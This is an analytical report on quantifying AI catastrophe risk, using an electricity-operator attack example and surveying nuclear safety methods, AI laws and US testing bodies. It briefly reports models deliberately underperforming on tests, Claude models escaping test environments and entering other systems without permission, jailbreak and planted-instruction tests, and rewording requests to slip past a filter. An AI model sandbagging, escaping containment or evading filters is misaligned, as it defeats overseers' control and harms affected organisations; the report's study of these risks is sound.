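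Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks as the main tool for judging when cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. They use phishing as an example, dividing AI's effect into nodes for more realistic messages, better targeting, automation and a larger volume of attacks. In one experiment they cite, 54 percent of people clicked on links in phishing emails that an automated system had researched and written, about the same as for emails by human experts and compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. This kind of evidence fits the nodes well. The rise in recorded phishing attacks, which roughly quadrupled between spring 2020 and spring 2025, is harder to use because criminals had reasons other than AI to send more of them.

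The paper also cites networks that researchers have built for ship collisions and for chemical plants, where a fire in one unit can spread to others. Major accidents are rare in both settings too, so the researchers had to rely partly on experts. These examples show that a network can organise limited evidence, but they are less helpful for modelling attackers who change their plans, because they deal with accidents.

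Large networks need many probabilities. A node with ten incoming arrows from yes-or-no variables needs one for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so an analyst who wants to model attackers and defenders reacting to each other has to make a separate copy of the variables for each period. Analysts also need to keep reviewing the structure as well as the numbers, because a network that lacks a node for a new method of attack will give the wrong answer even if it processes new evidence correctly.

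The two approaches overlap, because SaferAI also stores its scenarios as small Bayesian networks and uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the results. SaferAI deliberately keeps these networks sparse. An analyst can use them to calculate the total probability of a successful attack, but not to work out how success at one step should change the estimate for any other step. That is enough for an agency that wants to estimate the yearly loss from a particular attack or decide which step to defend. A fuller network is worth the effort if several kinds of evidence keep arriving, or if a few common causes affect many scenarios, as when an agency wants to track whether the risk is nearing a level that would trigger action. The electricity operator could reasonably start with the simple formula plus one node for the skill of the attackers' AI.

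### Margins and uncertainties

The weapons laboratories have another way of dealing with uncertainty, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Livermore and Los Alamos developed it in the early 2000s for the ageing nuclear weapons that they could no longer test. Engineers identify the conditions a weapon must meet at each stage. For each one, they compare the margin $M$, the gap between the expected performance and the minimum that is needed, with the uncertainty $U$ in both:

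$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{\text{expected performance} - \text{minimum required}}{\text{combined uncertainty}}$$

For example, the first stage of a weapon has to release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose the first stage is expected to release 10 units and the second needs 7, and each figure could be wrong by 1. The margin is 3, the combined uncertainty is at most 2, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.5. A ratio above one means the first stage should set off the second even if both figures are wrong in the unfavourable direction. If the ratio falls toward one as parts age, engineers can increase the margin by replacing parts, or reduce the uncertainty with experiments and better simulations.

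The ratio depends on how analysts combine the uncertainties. If the two errors are independent, analysts may take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 1.4 instead of 2 and gives the same stage a ratio of 2.1. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the laboratories still disagreed about how to define and calculate some of these quantities. To use the ratio in the risk formula, an analyst also has to assume how likely errors of different sizes are, because the ratio isn't a probability.

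The method suits AI risks where a barrier has a measurable limit. Suppose the electricity operator's staff find and remove intruders within 24 hours, give or take 12, and attackers with current AI need 72 hours, give or take 12, to reach the control equipment. The margin is 48 hours and the combined uncertainty is 24, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If a new AI model lets attackers reach the equipment in 36 hours, with the same uncertainty, the margin shrinks to 12 hours and the ratio to 0.5. The operator would learn, before any attack succeeded, that its defences had become inadequate, which it could not learn from a count of past incidents.

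The method has much less support for AI than for weapons, though. For weapons, the laboratories know the physics and have data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests. Weapons also age slowly, whereas a new AI model can remove most of a margin in a day. Attackers may also look for the weakest point, such as a holiday weekend when the staff take three days to respond. Analysts can partly allow for this by using the operator's worst response time instead of the average, but they can't calculate a margin for a route nobody has thought of. The method is therefore promising for checking individual safeguards but unsuitable for estimating the total risk, or the chance that an AI system would act against its operators.

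### Which uncertainties matter

In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the inputs and sees how much the result moves. Because the electricity operator's factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. What distinguishes them is how uncertain each one is. Here the analyst varies one factor at a time across an illustrative range and keeps the others at their values with AI:

| Factor | Plausible range | Expected loss a year |
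|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.1 to 0.9 | $10 million to $86 million |
| Entry | 0.5 to 0.7 | $24 million to $34 million |
| Spread | 0.17 to 0.66 | $12 million to $48 million |
| Disruption | 0.05 to 0.5 | $7 million to $72 million |
| Mean loss per success | $1 billion to $4 billion | $14 million to $58 million |

The number of attempts accounts for only a fifth of the increase from AI, but it is the largest source of uncertainty. Better tests of how AI helps attackers get into office networks would hardly change the estimate, even if those tests are the easiest to run.

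The most useful study also depends on the decision. The spare transformers in the earlier example cost $4 million a year and prevent half of all long power cuts, so they are worth buying if the expected loss is above $8 million a year. The expected loss is $4 million without AI and $28.8 million with it, so the operator should buy them only in the case with AI. Of the five factors, only disruption could reverse that decision by itself, if its true value is at the bottom of its range. An official who can fund only one study before buying should therefore study the disruption step rather than the number of attempts.

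Changing one factor at a time can miss combinations that would change the decision. If there were 0.15 attempts a year and the spread probability were 0.2, both well within their ranges, the expected loss would be about $7 million and the purchase would no longer pay for itself. Analysts can find such combinations by checking which runs of the Monte Carlo simulation give an expected loss below $8 million.

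Sensitivity analysis of this kind tests the numbers but not the structure of the model. To test the structure, an agency needs competing models. Suppose the event tree gives the operator a 1.4 percent yearly chance of a long power cut. A second model, in which attackers pick the easiest target in the region, gives 0.6 percent, and a third, which uses the rate of past incidents, gives 0.2 percent. Weather forecasters often combine such results with Bayesian model averaging:

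$$P = w_1P_1 + w_2P_2 + w_3P_3$$

In weather forecasting, each weight $w$ reflects how well that model has predicted past weather. Jackson and colleagues note that this weighting has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw set of models. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the weights. Equal weights would give 0.73 percent, but that single figure would hide the disagreement between the models, and the reasons for the disagreement are more informative. The third model's estimate is low because most of its incidents happened before attackers had capable AI, so an official has grounds to discount it. The second model's estimate is low because attackers go elsewhere, which reduces the risk to this operator but not to the region.

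Three models that use the same benchmark scores and the same nine experts may agree simply because they share the same mistakes, so their agreement offers little reassurance. Murray and colleagues point out that if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately does badly, every risk model that relies on the test will underestimate the risk. They expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once analysts include it. An agency should therefore keep at least one model that doesn't depend on test scores, such as one based on what attackers have recently achieved.

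## Checking an estimate and comparing it with a risk threshold

Analysts cannot compare a model of AI catastrophes with past events, as an insurer can compare a model of flood damage with decades of flood records, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with the real outcomes it is meant to help prevent. The workshop did not settle how much checking would be enough. Analysts can still test parts of an estimate, and some of these tests could show that it is wrong.

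### Testing one step against a trial

The most direct check compares one step of the risk model with an experiment. Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts compare the results of an uplift trial with the model's estimates before they feed the results into the model. An estimate that analysts have already adjusted to fit a trial will agree with it automatically. Virologists' forecasts of the success rates in the Active Site laboratory trial were several times too high, and the error was detectable only because they had committed to their forecasts in advance.

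For the electricity operator, analysts could write down their range for the spread step, 17 to 66 percent, and then have testers run 20 attacks on a copy of the network. If none succeeded, the range would probably be too high, since even a 17 percent success rate would produce that result only about 2 percent of the time. Ten successes would fit the range, but the test would not measure the number of attempts, which is the largest uncertainty in the estimate. Testing each step separately also can't show whether the steps tend to succeed together.

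Where no trial is possible, analysts can at least check whether the model is stable. If a second group of experts supplies the numbers and the same factors are still the most important, the result depends less on who was on the panel, though the model could still be wrong about the world.

### Back-testing on past incidents

Back-testing means running a model on a past period and comparing its output with what happened. Suppose the country has 100 operators like the one in the example. The event tree gives each of them 0.002 long power cuts a year without AI, so together they should have had about two in the past ten years. If the power cuts arrive at random, the chance of none in that time is $e^{-2}$, or 14 percent. If the true rate were ten times lower, that chance would be 82 percent. A decade with no long power cuts is compatible with both rates, so it would be only weak evidence against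 the estimate.

The estimate with AI is easier to test because it is higher. At 0.0144 per operator per year, the 100 operators should have about four long power cuts in three years, and the chance of none is only about 1 percent. Officials who pooled the national record could find out fairly quickly if the estimate was much too high, although attackers' AI would also change in that time. Pooling works for harms that are rare for any one operator but more frequent across a whole country. It doesn't help with an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

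Records of attacks are poor. Participants in the workshop said that sources differ widely, especially on the amount of damage. Public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI was used in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. As more attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to find recent attacks made without AI to use as a baseline. An agency may therefore be able to check the total risk of an attack but not the share that AI added.

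### Counting near misses

Nuclear regulators faced the same shortage of accidents, so they studied near misses. The Lewis group's review of the Reactor Safety Study led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, according to an NRC staff paper. A precursor is an event that would have severely damaged a reactor's core if more things had gone wrong.

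NRC staff read the fault reports that plants file and score the serious faults. For an event such as the loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, given the event and whatever else failed. For a lasting condition, such as a broken backup generator, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC classes the event or condition as a precursor if that probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

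*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plants filed 165 event reports, and the staff set aside 141 of them after a first reading. They analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection and had no event report. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74, so a simple count would not have shown where most of the risk lay. The data also show specific weaknesses, such as in backup diesel generators, which were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the programme's record for a three-year period.

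Near misses give analysts far more evidence than accidents do. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, 26 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005 scored above one in 1,000. Three of them, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, scored above one in ten. American commercial reactors had only one core melt in that period, at Three Mile Island.

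The method is only partly independent of the risk model it checks. The events are real, but the staff use a risk model to work out how close each one came to disaster. If the model leaves out a route to an accident, they will underrate a near miss on that route.

An agency could apply the idea to cyberattacks by counting how far each one got. The event tree predicts that, with AI, the 100 operators will together face 30 attempts a year, with attackers entering the office network in 18 and reaching the control equipment in about seven. Suppose operators record 18 entries, but attackers reached the control equipment in only two. If the true probability of the spread step were 40 percent, the chance of two or fewer getting that far would be less than 1 percent. Either the estimate for that step is too high, or operators have missed or hidden some of the intrusions.

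One operator would see too few attacks to learn much from them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the nuclear programme likewise focuses on the combined risk from all American plants. The programme depends on plants reporting their faults, while victims of cyberattacks often stay silent. For loss of control, an agency could collect incidents but would struggle to score them, because analysts have not agreed on an event tree that shows how close an incident came to a catastrophe.

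### Outside reviewers and a log of assumptions

Reviewers can find mistakes that a team no longer notices, as the Lewis group did. The nuclear commission also has a permanent panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which publishes its objections in letters. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of the commission's risk thresholds, reports that the committee complained in 1986 that a draft policy lacked guidance on how to include uncertainty in decisions. Jackson and colleagues' participants wanted similar outsiders for AI, who could challenge a developer's risk model with their own information. Reviewers who see only the developer's evidence can check the reasoning but may miss what the developer missed.

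A risk model also goes out of date. A log of assumptions, like the one in Wisakanto and colleagues' method, can help analysts notice when this happens. The workshop participants mostly agreed that new evidence, and not only the calendar, should prompt an update. For the electricity operator, part of the log might look like this, with illustrative values:

| Assumption | Value | What would prompt a review |
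|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.3 | One group attacks many operators at once |
| Spread | 40% | A new model passes a cyber range that earlier ones failed |
| Disruption | 20% | Attackers with AI help manage to operate grid equipment |
| Loss above $1 billion if the attack succeeds | 60% | Staff restore power much faster or slower than expected in an exercise |

Events that justify reopening an estimate can come quickly. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. By November of that year, Anthropic had found that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of added risk in any of SaferAI's nine cyber models, which describe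 the AI of October 2025. A campaign that needs so little human labour is a good reason to reopen that assumption. But the agency has to learn of the campaign first, and the earliest evidence would be in usage logs held by developers.

### The nuclear safety goals

Even with a well-checked estimate, an official needs a risk threshold to decide what to do. A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and harm above which a set action follows. The nuclear commission adopted its version, the safety goals, in 1986 after a two-year trial of an earlier draft. Their general aim was that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby.

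Two numerical limits made this more definite. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident is about one in 2,000, the first limit is about one in 2 million a year.

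These limits are hard to apply, because whether a reactor meets them depends on the weather and on where people live. The commission therefore used accident frequencies as substitutes. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. In a country with 100 reactors, the core damage figure still allows about a 1 percent chance of core damage somewhere each year.

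The second figure caused problems for years because nobody had defined "large". In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits it was meant to represent, and the commission let them stop trying to define it. The staff instead proposed combining the core damage figure with a limit of about one in ten on the chance that the containment building fails after core damage. Tests of AI capabilities are also substitutes for measuring harm directly, and a substitute that is easy to measure can correspond poorly to the harm it represents.

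According to the NRC history, the commission decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were still too large for the numbers to serve as licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with fixed rules on design and operation. The goals help the commission judge whether those rules are good enough for plants in general, and whether a proposed safety upgrade would reduce the risk enough to be worth considering.

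The goals also omit contaminated land and other economic losses, which the commission debated at length. An AI policy that copied their focus on deaths would not cover a power cut that cost $2 billion but killed nobody.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, under which a test result or a described ability triggers extra precautions. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" level, for example, includes a model that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The coding company Magic came closer to a numerical threshold. One of its criteria is that a malicious user who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This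 criterion still doesn't specify what probability counts as substantial or how many such people would try.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that these thresholds, like the test scores they are based on, often leave out outside conditions such as who the attackers are. A particular safeguard is then hard to justify, because nobody has linked it to a particular harm.

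Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance that a model may not raise the yearly chance of a certain loss by more than a stated amount. Analysts then build a risk model and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check whether each new model reaches it.

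The electricity example shows how this would work. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. The event tree has 0.3 attempts a year, a 60 percent chance of entry and a 20 percent chance of disruption, and 60 percent of successful attacks cost more than $1 billion. The highest acceptable probability for the spread step is then

$$p_{\text{spread}} = \frac{0.01}{0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.46$$

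Testers could look for the cyber range score that corresponds to a 46 percent chance of success in a real network, and require new safeguards for any model that scores higher. But if attackers made twice as many attempts, the highest acceptable probability would fall to 23 percent, which existing models would already exceed. A capability threshold set this way needs revising whenever the threat changes, even if the models stay the same.

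Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. Officials can set the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow much more danger in one field than in the other. A company that commits to a limit in advance also can't decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the commitment gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Because of this, and because AI risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. That seems right, and it is close to how the nuclear commission uses its safety goals. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

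### What the laws require

The new laws on advanced AI specify the size of a harm more precisely than its probability. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It doesn't state how probable the harm must be. The $2 billion cost of the hypothetical power cut is mostly lost output, not property damage or loss, so the attack might not qualify.

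Jackson and colleagues summarise New York's RAISE Act as requiring large developers to have safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted development of biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

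Jackson and colleagues describe these laws as part of a shift toward enforceable limits based on measurable risk. So far the laws only partly fit that description, because they specify how large an attack must be to count but not how unlikely it must be before a developer may ignore it.

The European Union's code of practice goes further by asking developers who sign it to estimate the probability of a harm as well as its severity. They may give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely", or as a range of numbers. The code also asks them to define levels of acceptable risk, but mainly in terms of what a model can do.

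### A threshold for the electricity operator

Suppose a regulator adopts the 1 percent limit as a direct test: the yearly chance of an attack that costs the operator's region more than $1 billion must stay below it. The event tree gives 0.0144 successful attacks a year with AI, and 60 percent of them would exceed the amount, so the central estimate is

$$0.0144 \times 0.6 = 0.86\ \text{percent}$$

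The operator passes if the regulator uses the central estimate. As in the earlier simulation, suppose the number of attempts and the probabilities of spread and disruption each have a 90 percent range from half to double their central value. The 90 percent range for the result is then about 0.26 to 2.9 percent. If the regulator requires the upper end of that range to be below the limit, the operator fails by a wide margin.

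A third option is to compare the mean with the threshold, which it also exceeds. If 0.86 percent is the median, the mean is about 1.1 percent, because doubling a factor adds more risk than halving it removes. The nuclear commission chose to compare means with its safety goals, but also asked its staff to study the uncertainties. If a regulator sets a 1 percent threshold without specifying which figure to compare with it, whoever does the calculation makes that choice.

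The regulator also has to specify whose risk the limit covers. If each of the 100 operators were at 1 percent and the attacks were independent, the country would have a 63 percent chance each year of at least one such loss. For a developer, the relevant figure might be the added risk. Without AI, the chance is 0.12 percent, so AI adds about 0.74 percentage points, but that increase is the combined effect of every model attackers use.

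British nuclear regulators use two thresholds instead of one. According to Koessler and colleagues, they treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, under a principle that many industries use, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With limits of, say, 5 percent and 0.1 percent, the electricity operator's whole range would fall in the middle band, and the argument would be about which safeguards are worth buying instead of the estimate's exact value. Critics find "grossly disproportionate" vague. In 2026 the American NRC proposed dropping a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules in favour of what it called a less subjective approach.

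### The charge of false precision

A sceptic would say that the difference between an estimate of 0.86 percent and a limit of 1 percent is meaningless when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. On the assumptions above, there is about a 42 percent chance that the true figure is over the limit. The estimate is also easy to manipulate. Lowering the spread probability from 40 to 35 percent, which no reviewer could refute, would reduce the mean from 1.1 percent to just below 1 percent.

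More detail may not help, because each added step needs another poorly supported number. The workshop participants saw value in combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the right order of magnitude. The electricity estimate would then be around 1 percent, probably between 0.3 and 3 percent, which better reflects what the analyst knows.

The usual reply is that many decisions don't need an accurate total. Suppose the operator can afford either better emergency training, which would halve the probability of disruption, or stronger logins, which would reduce the probability of entry by a fifth. If the two cost the same, and the risk is the number of attempts multiplied by these probabilities, training reduces the risk more, whether there are 0.03 attempts a year or three. An error in the number of attempts changes both reductions by the same factor, so it can't change which is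 larger, though it can change whether either option is worth the money.

The nuclear record supports this reply. In 1985 the advisory committee agreed with the commission's staff that probabilistic methods had proved very valuable for setting priorities, even though the commission still would not license a plant on the basis of their results. Certifying that a system is safe is much harder than ranking safeguards, because the analyst must show that the total risk, including the risk from routes to harm that nobody has listed, is below the limit. No current method can do that for a general-purpose AI model. A reasonable agency would use its estimates now to choose safeguards and direct research, and treat a result near a threshold as a reason to investigate.

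### Where a fixed prohibition works better

Some risks are poorly suited to a probability threshold. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright rather than setting an acceptable yearly chance of their use. Touzet and colleagues likewise argue for firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and for using probabilities for the rest.

A prohibition works best when the harm could be extreme, nobody can estimate its probability, and inspectors can easily check compliance. For example, a regulator could forbid any AI agent to disconnect a substation without an engineer's approval. An inspector could check the operator's control settings in an afternoon, and the rule would block one route to a power cut even if nobody knew how likely an agent was to misbehave. The regulator could also forbid developers to give an agent access to its own weights. Such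 prohibitions are probably more useful than a numerical limit for loss of control, where probability estimates are least reliable.

Prohibitions are much less suitable for general abilities. A ban on models that can find flaws in software would also deny them to the operator's own security staff, and a ban on models that give "meaningful" help to attackers would again require measuring how much help is too much. Even a clear prohibition has a drawback. If an engineer has to approve every disconnection, an agent can't isolate a damaged line in the first second of a fault, and the regulator has to judge whether that delay is more dangerous than letting the agent act without approval.

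## What public bodies measure now

The public bodies that test AI could supply some of the evidence for a threshold or a prohibition, but they publish almost no risk estimates. Most of their tests measure capability. They also test safeguards, which here means the filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests and the model's resistance to manipulation by outsiders. In the United States, intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the national laboratories share the testing.

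### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. With the Treasury and CISA, the NSA had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director both sets the standard and applies it, and that the term has no public definition.

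A developer can ask for a decision on whether a model is covered while still building it. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The public release may come some time after that.

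Developers don't have to take part, and the order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have given the government 90 days. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early August a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline and were discussing what to do next.

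Thirty days is long enough to run question sets and cyber ranges, but not a laboratory trial like Active Site's eight-week one or a typical Delphi panel. An agency that wanted a risk estimate before release would need to prepare the event tree and most of the probabilities in advance, leaving only the new test results to add.

An analyst working for the electricity operator may never see those results, because officials can share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but don't have to publish anything. Even a public list of covered models would be of limited use, because it wouldn't distinguish a model that barely reaches the threshold from one that far exceeds it.

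Other parts of the order could reduce the operator's risk. CISA must make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for local utilities and other intended users to get. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the tests could miss important models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government has already restricted a model because of its capabilities, even though the testing framework is voluntary.

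Results for the newest models also indicate what models that anyone can download will soon be able to do. AISI, citing outside data, estimated in late 2025 that downloadable models were four to eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If that gap holds, attackers will have the hacking skills of today's newest models, without the developers' safeguards, in a little over half a year. An estimate of next year's risk should therefore include attacks that use downloadable models with those skills.

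### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Developers of the most advanced models are supposed to set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

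The audits mainly test safeguards. Auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But a model that works as intended can still add to the risk, because developers want their models to find flaws in software and an attacker can use the same ability against the electricity operator.

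According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", signed the same day, gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The definition could affect what agencies measure if later rules apply only to systems that meet it.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

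The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These topics roughly match the three groups of harm that risk modellers focus on, although nuclear weapons are not named.

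The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, will also build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in testing.

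Such reports could form the basis for a count of near misses like the one nuclear regulators keep. But to turn incidents into a rate, an analyst also needs to know how many times the models ran. Four incidents in 10,000 test runs would be a rate of one in 2,500, while four in 10 million would be one in 2.5 million. Nuclear regulators know how many years each reactor has operated. Michael's system would need the equivalent figure from every developer, along with a common definition of an incident. Otherwise, a company that looked harder for problems would appear more dangerous than one that ignored them.

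### CAISSI and NIST

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. When the Commerce Department reorganised the centre in June 2025, it asked for unclassified tests of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also asked for assessments of foreign AI systems.

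The centre depends on agreements with developers. Its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for public reporting of the results. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these cover joint research and testing before and after release, and that the centre had renegotiated the earlier agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but was not among the six signatories of the September accord.

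The centre has published some evaluations. In late 2024 it and AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models used for comparison. The testers also planted instructions meant to make an AI agent abandon its user's task and do something harmful. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models.

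The difference in safeguards is large, but it doesn't justify multiplying a risk by 12. Anyone can download and modify DeepSeek's models, so a determined attacker could remove the safeguards. The 94 percent figure is therefore most informative about casual misuse.

CAISI's other recent work includes DualChem and the draft guidance on uplift. NIST says CAISI has also published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. If developers followed these practices, their incident reports might be easier to compare.

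NIST itself also tests AI. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. NIST also runs a consortium whose six task groups work on different aspects of AI measurement and evaluation.

NIST's best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which describes risk in terms of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next version, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Organisations can use the framework as a guide to measuring and managing the risks of their own AI systems, but it doesn't contain an estimate of the risk to the country.

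### The Energy Department's laboratories

President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Department of Energy (DOE) to develop tools for testing whether an AI model's output could create nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop safeguards against those threats and plan testbeds, facilities where researchers can try out AI systems safely.

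Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but much of the work continued. Los Alamos had described its study with OpenAI as support for the order, and it published the results almost a year after the repeal. In a separate national security memorandum, signed in October 2024, Biden told the department's nuclear weapons agency to prepare rapid tests of whether AI models increase nuclear and radiological risks. He told the NSA to do the same for hacking, so the classified cyber tests of 2026 have a precedent. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, lists the memorandum as enacted.

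In June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that overlaps with the 2023 order. It tells the Secretary of Energy and several security officials to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing. The memorandum is narrower than the 2023 order because it is mainly about protecting AI from attackers.

In November 2024 the AI testing centre at NIST set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the DOE and ten of its laboratories. They planned to share expertise and run joint tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. The group combines the centre's access to models with the classified knowledge of the weapons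 laboratories and intelligence agencies.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, has done this kind of test with Anthropic. Starting in April 2024, its experts tested in a classified setting whether Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 the two organisations announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or concerning. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations.

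Even an accurate filter may fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a filter misses 5 percent of dangerous requests. If someone rewords a request 20 times and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\ \text{percent}$$

The misses are probably not independent, because a filter that recognises a topic may catch every version, and the developer might suspend the account after the first few attempts. An analyst would need to know about both.

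Los Alamos National Laboratory has a standing AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group, which studies the benefits and dangers of AI tools. Los Alamos reported in 2024 that earlier written tests had found a "mild uplift" from GPT-4 in providing information relevant to biological threats. This finding was part of the reason for moving on to laboratory work.

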